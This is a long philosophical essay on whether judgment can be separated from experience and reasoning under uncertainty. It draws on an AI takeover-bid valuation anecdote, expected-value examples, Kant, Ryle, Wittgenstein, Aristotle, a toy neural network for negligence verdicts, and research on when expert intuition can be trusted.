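# Can Judgment Be Separated from Experience and Reasoning under Uncertainty?

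## What the question is and why it matters who is right

Judgment is the ability to reach a sound decision when no stated rule settles the case. Executives, judges and doctors rely on it, and many people expect it to stay with humans no matter how much analysis they hand to artificial intelligence (AI). Others argue that judgment consists of what someone has learned from past cases plus skill at reasoning from uncertain evidence, and that a machine can acquire both. The disagreement affects who should make the final decision when a company makes a takeover bid, a court sets bail or a hospital picks a treatment.

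In January 2026 the New York Times published a statement of the first view, *Humans Possess One Thing That A.I. Does Not*, by Blair Effron, a co-founder of the investment bank Centerview Partners. Effron describes a board that wanted to know how much to offer for a business. The advisers fed a large amount of data into an AI model, which returned a valuation he thought was low. The chief executives of the two companies were on bad terms, and the advisers debated whether the offer would have to be higher because of this. The company offered the model's figure anyway and the seller refused it, but a higher offer later succeeded. "The model could not account for the interpersonal dynamics," Effron concludes. "Judgment could." He defines judgment as a capacity to arbitrate among competing values and opinions when trade-offs are unavoidable, and he calls it uniquely human.

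Effron thinks the model lacked a faculty, but a simpler explanation is that it didn't know the two chief executives had a bad relationship. *Another Bad Critique of AI, in the New York Times* (2026), a sarcastic blog post of 26 January, complains that Effron never specifies whether the training data included this "crucial fact". A model would be more likely to get a fact about two particular people from the documents and instructions for the task than from its training data. The complaint still holds, because nothing in Effron's account indicates that anyone told the model about the relationship.

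Two checks would help distinguish the readings. One is to add a paragraph about the feud to the model's inputs and see whether the recommended bid goes up. The other is to give the model's original data to an experienced banker who has never heard of either chief executive. If that banker also recommends a low bid, then the information made the difference in Effron's case. He reports neither check, which is unsurprising in a newspaper column.

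A defender of judgment as a separate faculty could still reply that nobody had identified the feud as a relevant fact for Effron either. Someone in the room picked it out of everything they knew about the two companies and saw that it was relevant to the price. On this view, the skill is noticing which facts matter, and a model that needs a person to point them out lacks it. This argument is better than Effron's, but a single bid is not enough evidence to settle it.

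It matters who is right because the remedies differ. If the model lacked a faculty, boards should keep experienced people in charge and hire what Effron calls "a generalist with judgment". If it lacked a fact, they would do better to spend the money on getting such facts to the model. And if the problem is that nobody can hold a model to account for a bad bid, neither remedy will help, and the board needs a rule about who signs.

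### The parts of a decision

"Judgment" refers to several things in Effron's story, so it helps to break the decision into parts. Most of those parts come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty.

| Part | What it is | In the takeover bid |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The actions open to the decision-maker | Offer the model's figure, offer more, or walk away |
| States | Ways the world might be that affect how an action turns out | The lowest price the seller would take |
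| Probabilities | How likely each state is | The chance that the seller would take the model's figure |
| Payoffs | How good or bad each outcome is for the people the decision serves | What the business is worth to the buyer, less the price |
| Commitment | Binding oneself to one option | Sending the offer |

The standard way to combine the middle three is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying an action's payoff in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the results. For an action *a*, EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × V(*a*, *s*), summed over the states *s*. Under the theory, the best action is the one with the highest total.

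The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes it stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Taking it therefore has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A second walker who minds the rain less might value taking the umbrella at 4, leaving it on a dry day at 8, and leaving it on a wet day at 2. For this walker, taking it has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Both walkers have the same forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order, but they should act differently because they differ in how much worse they consider one outcome than another.

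The same arithmetic shows how the feud could have changed the bid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the business is worth 100 million to the buyer, who can offer 80 or 90, and that the seller will certainly take 90 but may hold out against 80. The buyer gains 20 if an offer of 80 succeeds, 10 if it offers 90, and nothing if the seller refuses. If the seller has a 0.7 chance of taking 80, the low bid has an expected value of 14 and beats the high one. If the two chief executives loathe each other and the chance is really 0.3, the low bid is worth only 6 and the buyer should offer 90. The feud affects the choice only by changing this probability. To get the probability right, the adviser has to know about the feud and have some sense of how much hostility raises a price, and the second looks like experience.

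Those figures assume a single offer, but in Effron's case the buyer made a second one. If a refusal at 80 doesn't reduce the buyer's chance of buying at 90, opening at 80 is the better plan even with the feud. Its expected value is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13, against 10 for opening at 90. A refusal may well reduce that chance, since a rival can step in or the low offer can offend a seller who already dislikes the buyer. Still, the refusal alone doesn't show that the model's figure was a bad opening bid. The seller's later agreement doesn't show that the buyer got a good price either, since sellers also accept overpayments.

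Effron tells another story in which the gap is in the payoffs. A client wanted to raise capital by selling part of its business. An AI-assisted analysis favoured selling a slow-growing unit that fitted the company's mission, while Effron favoured selling a volatile, fast-growing unit that did not. More knowledge of the market might not have closed that gap, because somebody had to decide how much money the mission was worth. Effron acknowledges that it is too soon to know which choice was right.

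An adviser can finish the calculations for a decision without committing anyone to act. Princeton University's *What is a decision?* credits the decision scientist Ron Howard with separating plans from commitments in 1966, when he described a commitment as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, draws a similar distinction for organisations between predicting what will happen, evaluating a case against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising the organisation to act on them. He separates these because machines can make one of them easier without making the others easier.

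### What "separate" could mean

The word "separated" is vague in this question. It could mean that someone can *define* judgment without mentioning experience or reasoning, *acquire* it without them, or *exercise* it while someone else supplies the experience and does the reasoning. By comparison, fluency in Portuguese can be defined without mentioning practice, but hardly anyone acquires it without practice, and a tourist who has neither can hire an interpreter.

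Philosophers disagree about how to define judgment. According to the Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *The Deliberate Holding of Unproven Beliefs*, Michael Oakeshott treated experience and judgment as identical, so on his view they cannot be separated even in thought. Effron's definition mentions neither experience nor inference. *"Good judgement" and its components* takes a middle position by counting understanding of the world as one of several ingredients. People sometimes hold this understanding only as implicit predictions, perhaps drawn from experience.

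Writers disagree much less about how people acquire judgment. In *The Power of Example*, Thiele traces the idea that practical judgment develops through experience back to Aristotle, but adds that only some experience produces it. Duncan (2026) takes a similar view in *How Do Workers Develop Good Judgment in the AI Era?*, where he worries that AI increases the need for judgment while taking away the hands-on work through which people used to develop it.

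Institutions routinely split up the work of exercising judgment. In a trial, expert witnesses supply the experience and the jury returns the verdict. Effron's board was in much the same position, where a model produced the valuation, bankers contributed what they knew about the people, and the company made the offer.

An argument can succeed for one of these meanings and fail for another. Even if people acquire judgment only through experience, judgment may be more than experience. Jurors can reach a verdict on other people's evidence, but this does not prove that they have a special faculty.

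### Three positions

The first position holds that judgment is a distinct capacity. Chakravarti (2026) defends it for juries in *AI is showing up in court cases*. In her view, jurors judge well partly by imagining themselves in the defendant's place and feeling the gravity of perhaps punishing an innocent person. She argues that an AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must consider what kind it is. They have to decide whether their doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence falls short. She draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguished judgment from calculation because judgment involves deliberating about how ethical ideals apply in particular conditions. Her point about doubt is probably the weaker one, since statisticians already distinguish uncertainty that more evidence would reduce from uncertainty that it would not. Her claim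 that a verdict needs someone who feels its gravity is harder to express as a calculation.

Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a commentary on Zoe McCallum's article about the justice system, also sides with human judgment. He accepts that humans are far more biased than current AI systems, but he thinks people can sense countless variations behind a decision that they could never name, because they have 86 billion neurons and AI systems are "still toys" by comparison. This argument supports the human judge for now, but it rests on a difference in scale, which can change, so it does not show that judgment is a different kind of thing.

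The view that judgment reduces to experience and inference opposes both. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held a strong form of it. In remarks that DeLong (2017) posted in *Must-Watch*, he predicted that a robot would reason better statistically, have more emotional intelligence and be wiser than people, because wisdom is breadth of view and people are narrow and noisy thinkers. In Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman* (2018), he anticipated the Effron sort of case by a few years. He supposed that a robot watching a couple at home would learn to read them and that every other robot would then share what it had learned. He called this a guess. It depends on the machine being there to watch, and a feud between two chief executives may leave few traces that a model could learn from.

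*Heavy is the Head*, an essay by the head of a people-analytics department, partly agrees with Kahneman. It argues that a veteran of 25 years used to outperform a sharp analyst with three years' experience largely because the veteran had seen more reorganisations and bad hires, and that AI can now supply the patterns learned from them in seconds. Open Magazine's *AI and the Judgment Trap* likewise concludes that much of what people call judgment was "pattern recognition conducted under slower conditions", but it makes an exception for some parts of judgment, including the sense of what is worth noticing or pursuing.

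*Heavy is the Head* reaches the third position, that what matters is accountability. Its author thinks better data may supply the context a model lacks, and perhaps also remove the difference between its reasoning and a human's, but expects people to go on wanting someone who answers for a bad decision. A related claim, which also doesn't require humans to be better at deciding, is about conflicts of values. In IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier gives the example of one person's right to play music against another's right to quiet. No fact settles that conflict, and he expects people to keep such decisions for themselves.

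Public arguments tend to conflate the positions. In *Human Judgement Is the Most Powerful Technology in the AI Age*, Iceland's president, Tómasdóttir (2026), urges readers not to surrender "human judgment, accountability, or conscience to machines". A reader could agree about accountability and still think a machine might judge better.

### What the positions leave open

Even if judgment is a distinct capacity, it does not follow that only humans have it. Eyesight is distinct from memory and inference, yet engineers have built machines that do much of what eyesight does. The blog post against Effron points to a large literature on judgment in other animals, which would already make "uniquely human" false. Economists who treat judgment as a separate ingredient do not necessarily reserve it for people either. *A Theory of Decision-Making and Artificial Intelligence*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb,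 uses the word for one specific skill, working out what outcomes are worth. Experts have also tried to set aside tasks that need tacit knowledge or social intelligence as beyond machines, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *what will remain for people to do* finds that such boundaries have not held up well as technology has progressed. That record does not prove that the next boundary will fail, but anyone proposing one should explain why it would hold.

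If judgment instead reduces to experience and inference, humans may still have a role. The relevant experience may exist only in a few people's heads, as knowledge of the feud perhaps did. A person may also hold authorization, the standing to commit others to a decision, despite being worse at deciding. A surgeon usually knows more than the patient about how an operation will go, but the patient still signs the consent form. Hill separates authorization from the other functions without assuming that people perform any of them better, and he notes that human reviewers can be biased, overloaded or politically motivated.

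Neither label, then, fixes what people should do, and it is more useful to put three questions to each part of a decision:

1. Is it more than experience and inference?
2. Can a machine learn it from records?
3. Does it need a person?

The answers can differ between tasks within a single bid. Estimating the chance that an angry seller will refuse seems to be a matter of experience and inference, but there may be too few records to learn from, and a person may not need to make the estimate once somebody has written the facts down. Sending the offer takes almost no skill, but it is unclear whether the seller, the shareholders and the courts will accept a commitment that no person made.

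## Applying a general rule to a particular case

Immanuel Kant argues in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), that judgment is a capacity of its own. He calls the understanding the faculty of rules, and judgment the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a given rule. He argues that further rules cannot replace judgment, because somebody would still have to apply them.

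Many legal standards raise this problem. One requires people to use reasonable care to avoid injuring others, and to pay if they don't. Suppose a shop assistant mops up a spill, leaves the floor wet and props a warning sign against the nearest shelf. A customer who doesn't notice the sign slips and breaks a wrist. Did the shop use reasonable care?

A judge might look for a second rule, for instance that a shop uses reasonable care if it gives adequate warning of a hazard. The judge then has to decide whether a sign against a shelf is adequate. A third rule could say that a warning is adequate if a customer paying ordinary attention would notice it. But this customer was reading a shopping list, and the judge has to decide whether that is ordinary attention. Each rule narrows the question but uses general words, so someone still has to decide whether the words fit what happened.

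The argument has six steps:

1. To apply a rule to a case, someone has to determine whether the case falls under the rule.
2. Suppose they can do this only by consulting a further rule.
3. The further rule is also general, so they have to determine whether the case falls under it.
4. By step 2, that takes yet another rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can consult an endless series of rules, yet people do apply rules to cases.
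6. So step 2 is false, and at some point people apply a rule without consulting another.

Kant's regress argument seems sound, and it doesn't depend on the vagueness of "reasonable". If the rule said that a sign must stand within two metres of the spill, someone would still have to recognise a sign and a spill, though recognising a sign is easy. The argument proves that people must at some point do something other than consult a rule, but it doesn't establish whether this is difficult or rare. If a safety manual left staff only with questions a child could answer, Kant's argument would still apply, but it would be a poor reason to hire people with good judgment.

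Kant also calls judgment a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach, and says that no school can make up for the lack of it. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still make mistakes in applying them. In a footnote he equates a lack of judgment with stupidity, which he thinks has no remedy. None of this follows from the six steps. They show that memorising rules is not enough to give someone the ability to apply them, but people might still be born with that ability or acquire it through practice.

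Kant exempts a few concepts, such as cause, because he thinks philosophy can specify in advance what they apply to. Reasonable care is not one of them. He also doesn't explain how people apply ordinary concepts. The concept "dog", he says, is a rule by which the imagination can sketch a four-footed animal in general, without picturing any one dog. He calls this "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul" and doubts that anyone will ever discover how the imagination does it.

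### Knowing how

A similar regress led Gilbert Ryle to reject the idea of a special faculty. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) attacks the view that people act intelligently by first considering a suitable principle and then acting on it. People can also consider principles intelligently or stupidly, so if considering one intelligently required first considering another, nobody could ever start. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

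His main example is a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them on demand and still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim at the right moment. If he does, he may not see that it is the right one, or how to use it. Giving him another maxim about when to use the first ones wouldn't help, because he wouldn't know how to apply that one either.

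Ryle finds the same difficulty in logic, using a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds a statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see it, and no number of extra statements will help. The pupil lacks the ability to infer one statement from others. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the problem with an instruction manual, which is useless to someone who doesn't know what a screwdriver is or how to use one.

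Ryle calls the missing thing "knowing how", as opposed to "knowing that" something is the case. He thinks doing something intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, without an additional mental act or organ, just as a tidy room need not contain more furniture than an untidy one. People usually work out the rules afterwards from what skilled practitioners do. Good cooks came before the recipes of Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, and people argued validly before Aristotle wrote down the principles of logic. Kant and Ryle accept much the same regress but disagree about whether there is a special faculty, so the regress cannot settle that question.

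Ryle considers the objection that skilled people follow rules without noticing, and calls it a shuffle. Even if the clever player has unspoken knowledge of the maxims, he argues, a fool could have the same knowledge and fail to use it. This answer works against rules that are stored until someone uses them. It is weaker against an unspoken rule that consists in how a person responds to positions on the board, since nobody could have that rule and fail to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* similarly limits his argument. By "knowing that" he meant considering recipes or other instructions to guide one's actions, and the entry warns against rereading the regress as an argument about hidden mental states.

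### Why examples and codes run out

Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule cast doubt on whether examples, or a stated rule, can show how someone will handle new cases. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) retells Wittgenstein's story of a pupil who learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil gets everything right up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. He may insist that he is going on in the same way and that everyone else is mistaken. His answers up to 1000 fit both what his teacher meant and what he does now. Testing him up to 2000 would have left the same doubt about later numbers. Hearing him say that he was adding 2 wouldn't have helped, because he would have said that whichever way he understood it.

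A law student could be in the same position. She might agree with the courts about a thousand wet floors and then give a bizarre verdict on the next one, and nothing in her first thousand verdicts would have ruled this out. People with similar training seldom diverge like this, but that is a fact about people, and neither the rule nor the list of examples guarantees it.

Philosophers disagree about what Wittgenstein wanted readers to conclude from the paradox in §201 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201* argues that he was opposing the idea that understanding always depends on interpretation. On that reading, his point is close to Kant's, since each interpretation would need interpreting too. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, replies that the paragraph undermines itself and so cannot be opposing any definite theory. The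 example of the pupil doesn't depend on which reading is right. It also gives no reason to favor humans over machines, because the evidence that a person has understood a rule is just as finite.

McDowell uses the example to defend a claim about ethics. He thinks it is a common prejudice that a reasonable person must be acting on some general principle, even if they can't state it. Even "add 2", where there is a principle to state, doesn't in his view work the way people imagine. Without the prejudice, he says, it is implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook could be written out as a code. However carefully someone drew up the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong even to that person. They needn't have changed their mind, since the code may never have captured what they thought.

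The regress applies even to a perfect code, because someone has to apply it, whereas McDowell denies that a perfect code exists. His example is kindness, which requires more than avoiding hurting people's feelings, because sometimes one person's right matters more than another's feelings. A kind person must be able to tell when this is so, and McDowell describes this ability as a sensitivity to what a situation requires, something like perception.

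A defender of codes could reply with rules that hold only in most cases, such as "avoid hurting people" and "respect their rights", plus an instruction to weigh them when they conflict. The counterexamples don't refute this code, but only because it leaves the hard part, weighing the rules, to the person applying it.

McDowell also doubts that good people decide by weighing reasons. In his account of courage, which he takes from Aristotle, the situation "silences" the risk to the brave person's life. In that situation the risk is no reason at all to run away, rather than a reason outweighed by the reasons for staying. This conflicts with expected-value reasoning, in which every outcome contributes to the total. A decision theorist could imitate silencing by giving the risk zero weight in the relevant cases, but would then need a way to identify those cases, and on McDowell's view no formula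 can do this.

### Experience in Aristotle and Kant

Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that knowing a general truth is not enough. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Deliberation can go wrong about the general rule or about the particular case. A person may not know that heavy water is bad, or may not know that the water in front of them is heavy.

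Aristotle attributes the second kind of failure to lack of experience. He observes that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. A clever boy can grasp the abstractions of mathematics, but practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particulars, which takes time. He therefore advises people to listen to the old and experienced even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has given them an eye for such things. Earlier in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that years alone are not enough, since a person of any age who lives by feeling will get no practical benefit from what they know.

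Kant also gives experience a role, although he trusts it less. He says people may judge badly because they lack the natural power or because they have not had enough training through examples and actual practice. He says the one great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgment, and he calls them its "go-cart", the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. People who lack talent can never do without them, in his view. He also thinks examples do some damage, because they seldom fit a rule exactly and they tempt people to use rules as formulas without understanding them.

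Kant's definition of judgment and Aristotle's definition of practical wisdom both leave out experience, but both philosophers give experience a role in judging well. Kant defines judgment as telling whether a case falls under a rule. Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a reasoned and true capacity to act with regard to human goods, which includes reasoning but not experience. Aristotle thinks people can't acquire judgment without experience. Kant thinks the underlying talent is inborn, but that even a talented doctor may misjudge a case for lack of practice.

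Aristotle considers whether people can exercise judgment using someone else's experience. He asks why people who want to act well shouldn't simply obey someone wise, since people who want to be healthy don't study medicine. He replies that a person can do what is just without being just, for example by obeying the law unwillingly. Obeying a wise person might therefore lead someone to act rightly, but it wouldn't make them wise. Kant accepts that people can borrow rules from others, but he says the power to use them correctly must belong to the learner. So neither of them separates judgment from experience in all three senses. Aristotle's reply matters less to someone who only wants the right decision. A patient with a broken wrist cares whether the treatment is correct, and may not mind if the doctor got it from a colleague.

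### Judgment learned in a profession

In the more recent *A Plea for Judgment*, Davis (2011) leaves out the inborn faculty almost entirely. He describes professional judgment as the disposition and ability to act as competent members of a discipline do. Someone who knew everything engineers know but lacked this judgment would be useful in the way a reference book is, but would not be a competent engineer. Students can get the body of knowledge from books and recorded lectures, but to acquire judgment they have to solve problems, work in laboratories and write reports under the supervision of people who already have good judgment. Davis allows that some of the difference between people may be inborn, and mentions that his son preferred machines from an early age while he himself preferred abstract arguments.

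For Davis, judgment is needed when there are reasons for different choices and no procedure would be enough to settle the matter. Two structural engineers can then recommend different designs for a skyscraper without either making a mistake. Davis distinguishes this from other things people confuse with judgment. Calling heads or tails on a fair coin is a decision, but it takes no judgment, because there is no reason to prefer either side. Looking up a word in a dictionary doesn't take judgment either, since anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same result.

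Davis also separates judgment from Aristotle's practical wisdom, which concerns the whole of life, while judgment can be limited to one area. A person may be shrewd in politics but judge badly in family matters, and Bobby Fischer could play brilliant chess at thirteen without being wise. This helps explain why some kinds of judgment develop early and others late. Davis notes that engineering and medicine have no equivalent of child chess champions.

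Some of his argument applies to machines. He says that judgment, being a disposition to act, must be embodied in a person. That doesn't follow, since things other than people have dispositions, as glass has a disposition to break. He also says that there can be no computer program for judgment as long as programs consist entirely of algorithms. His example is chess programs, which could already beat human players in 2011. He says they did it by calculating enormous numbers of moves, while people recognise patterns and think through only a few. That contrast has since weakened, because leading chess programs now combine calculation with trained networks that evaluate a position from the arrangement of its pieces.

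Davis acknowledges that he has no theory of how judgment works. He rejects the view that it is either arbitrary choice or a mechanical procedure, and says that philosophers still need to explain what intelligible process it could be instead. Without that explanation, it is hard to be confident about what could or could not exercise judgment.

### Classifying cases without a stated rule

Machine learning is one candidate for such a process. A neural network is a program that turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and adds up the results. Engineers start with arbitrary weights, show the network cases with known answers, and use an automatic procedure that changes the weights a little whenever the output is wrong.

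A toy version for wet floors needs only two inputs. Let *t* be how long the spill was on the floor, in tens of minutes, and *s* be 1 if there was a sign and 0 if there wasn't. The program computes a score, *z* = *w*₁*t* + *w*₂*s* + *b*, and converts it into a probability that the shop was negligent, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* start at zero, the probability is initially 0.5 for every case.

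Suppose the first training case is a spill that lay for 30 minutes with no sign, and the court found the shop negligent. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.5. A standard procedure adds to each weight the error times that weight's input times a small step, here 0.1. The weight on time becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, and *b*, whose input is always 1, becomes 0.05. The weight on the sign stays at zero because there was no sign. For the same case, the program now calculates a score of 0.5 and a probability of about 0.62, which is closer to the verdict. After many cases the weights settle at values that fit the verdicts fairly well, and the program can give a probability for a case it wasn't trained on.

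This toy model is simple enough that anyone could read a rule off its weights. Large networks pass the numbers through many layers, can take a written description of the case as input, and may have billions of weights. No person could read those weights as a statement of what reasonable care is. The network computes a verdict from the numbers for the case, and it doesn't have to look up such a statement or work out whether it covers the case.

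Kant's argument was about rules that someone has to understand and then apply. Someone might object that the network follows rules too, because a computer only executes instructions. But those instructions are about multiplying and adding, and none of them mentions floors or care. The arithmetic doesn't start the regress either, because engineers built the circuits to add, so nothing has to interpret a rule for adding. Someone could still call the complete set of weights one enormous rule, but in that sense the wiring of a judge's brain might be a rule too, and Kant's argument doesn't cover rules of that kind.

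So a machine can stop the regress by using something it learned. Kant's view still holds in part, because a network can't learn from verdicts unless it already has a structure and a procedure for changing its weights, and those come from engineers. Schlicht, in *Minds, Brains, and Deep Learning*, relates these networks to the old dispute between empiricists and rationalists over how much of the mind comes from experience. But a starting structure that engineers can build is very different from a talent that only people have.

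### Matching verdicts and grasping them

The best reply is that a network trained on verdicts learns to match them without understanding what makes them correct. Suppose large supermarkets lose most of the recorded cases because their cameras show how long each spill was left on the floor. A network that knew the size of the shop could learn to treat size as a sign of negligence, and it might agree with the courts nearly every time. But size doesn't make a shop negligent, and the network would underestimate the negligence of a small shop that left a spill for an hour. Some past verdicts will also be mistaken, and a system that only matches verdicts would learn those mistakes, while a judge who understands the standard can point them out.

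Ryle's distinction between drill and training fits this reply. Drill produces automatic habits, like those of a circus seal, while training produces a skill, so a recruit who has learned to shoot can recognise and correct his own mistakes. McDowell similarly says that people call a lioness courageous for defending her cubs only by courtesy. A virtuous person acts well because they see that the situation calls for it, and a blind instinct that produced the same behaviour would not be a virtue.

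Much of this objection can be tested. An examiner could change only the size of the shop and see whether the verdict changes. They could also describe a hazard unlike any in the records, or present a badly reasoned verdict and ask what is wrong with it. A network that failed would not have learned the standard, however well it matched the old cases. Researchers have begun to compare AI systems with people on questions of reasonableness, and the results may well differ between systems. If a system passed, Ryle's distinction would give little reason not to call its ability a skill, because he locates intelligence in how someone performs, not in a hidden accompaniment.

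McDowell's version is harder to test because it concerns why the agent acts as well as what it does. Two judges could give identical verdicts, one because the shop was careless and one out of habit. Some philosophers, including Brian Cantwell Smith, would add that a real judge must have something at stake in getting the case right, but the regress argument does not support that requirement.

It is also unclear what "correct" means for a standard like reasonable care. If the correct verdict is whatever competent judges would say after careful thought, a system that agreed with them on new and strange cases would largely meet the objection. If all the judges could be wrong, their past verdicts are imperfect evidence of the standard, and a law student who learned it from those verdicts would have the same problem as the network.

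## How experience produces good judgment, and when it fails to

Aristotle thought experience gives people an eye for particular cases, but he didn't explain how. In 1992 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess players, proposed that a cue in the situation brings back information the expert has stored in memory, and that this information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

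In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) both accept Simon's definition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, had spent much of his documenting intuitions that were right. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

The evidence for recognition is clearest in chess. Grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider them. Simon and William Chase estimated in 1973 that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take strong players about a decade to learn. A familiar pattern suggests a good move, so the master doesn't have to calculate every continuation.

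### How fire commanders decide

In 1986 Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of fire crews make decisions when they have no time to draw up a list of options. The researchers expected the commanders to save time by comparing only two. In fact the commanders usually thought of just one, and that was all they needed. Klein describes the process roughly like this:

1. The commander notices features of the fire that match a kind of fire he already knows.
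2. The match brings one plausible action to mind.
3. He imagines carrying out that action in this building.
4. If he thinks it will work, he gives the order. If he sees a flaw, he changes the plan, and if he can't easily fix it, he tries the next most plausible action.

Simon's definition covers only the first two steps. In the third, the commander reasons about what his action would cause. So Klein's model of expert intuition already combines experience with reasoning, and it doesn't require anything else.

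The model also helps with the argument that the real skill is noticing which facts matter. An adviser who has watched personal hatred wreck several deals will probably pay attention when two chief executives aren't speaking. A newcomer may hear the same gossip and think nothing of it. Experts can also notice when a case fits no pattern they know. Kahneman and Klein mention physicians who realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and deliberately search for the diagnosis. The physicians need stored patterns to see the mismatch, but they have to reason their way to the diagnosis.

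The evidence that fire commanders are skilled is weaker than the evidence for chess players, whose ratings are calculated from their wins and losses. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually rely on the opinions of colleagues, who might say that a fire would have spread less if a certain commander had been there. Colleagues see a lot, but they could mistake confidence for skill.

### When intuition deserves trust

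Experienced people also have worthless intuitions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and interviews. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

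Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

- The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. Public information about a company probably doesn't reveal whether its shares will rise, because traders would already have acted on it.
- The person needs an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

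A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but better bets win more often over time, so players can learn to recognise them.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth makes a related distinction between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate, and wicked ones, where it misleads. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of the patients he picked out did fall ill, but because he had infected them, so the plentiful feedback he got made his intuition seem excellent.

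In 1992, James Shanteau reviewed studies of experts and found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select personnel. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal, and that professionals often can't tell where their skill ends. A psychotherapist learns quickly whether a remark upset a patient but may never find out how the patient was doing five years later.

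Confidence is a poor guide to skill. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found only a small relation between their confidence and their accuracy.

### How many cases it takes

Some simple statistics show why the number of cases matters. Suppose an executive wants to know whether her method of choosing companies to buy succeeds 60 percent of the time or is no better than a coin toss. If the true success rate is 50 percent, the rate she observes over *n* cases will differ from it by luck, typically by about √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*), or 0.5/√*n*. Statisticians call this the standard error. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a difference of 10 percentage points:

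2 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.1, so √*n* = 10 and *n* = 100.

With a hundred cases, an executive whose true rate was 60 percent would reach the threshold only about half the time. She would need about 200 cases to reach it four times out of five.

If an executive makes ten acquisitions in her career, the standard error of her success rate is about 16 percentage points, and she would need nine successes to show statistically that she chooses better than chance. If her true success rate is 60 percent, she has roughly a one in twenty chance of getting nine or more. She would learn very little from six successes, since someone choosing by coin toss gets six or more about 38 percent of the time. If she started out thinking that true rates of 50 percent and 60 percent were equally likely, exactly six successes should raise her confidence in 60 percent only to about 55 percent. She may also have to wait years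 to learn whether an acquisition succeeded, and she can't observe what would have happened without it.

A loan officer who handles five applications a day makes a hundred decisions in four working weeks, but borrowers take months or years to default, so he doesn't yet know how most of his loans will turn out. If three borrowers in a hundred default, his first hundred loans will eventually give him three defaults to learn from. He never learns whether the people he turned down would have repaid. Kahneman and Klein classify loan approval as a task with weak cues, partly because defaults are rare, and think formulas should do it. A weather forecaster who predicts rain each day learns faster, because he gets a hundred clear results in little more than three months.

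The number of cases needed also depends on how large the difference is. At two standard errors, it is 1/*g*², where *g* is the gap between the true rate and 50 percent. Telling a 70 percent success rate from a coin toss takes 25 cases, and telling a 90 percent rate from one takes about six. So ten acquisitions could teach an executive that an approach nearly always fails, but not that one approach is slightly better than another.

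### What else an executive could learn from

Before signing each acquisition, the executive could predict how many engineers will leave, whether the largest customer will stay and how long it will take to merge the accounting systems. Ten predictions for each of ten deals would give her a hundred to check, most of them within a year or two. Predictions about the same deal tend to go wrong together, so she would learn less than she would from a hundred independent cases, but still more than she could from only the overall success or failure of ten deals.

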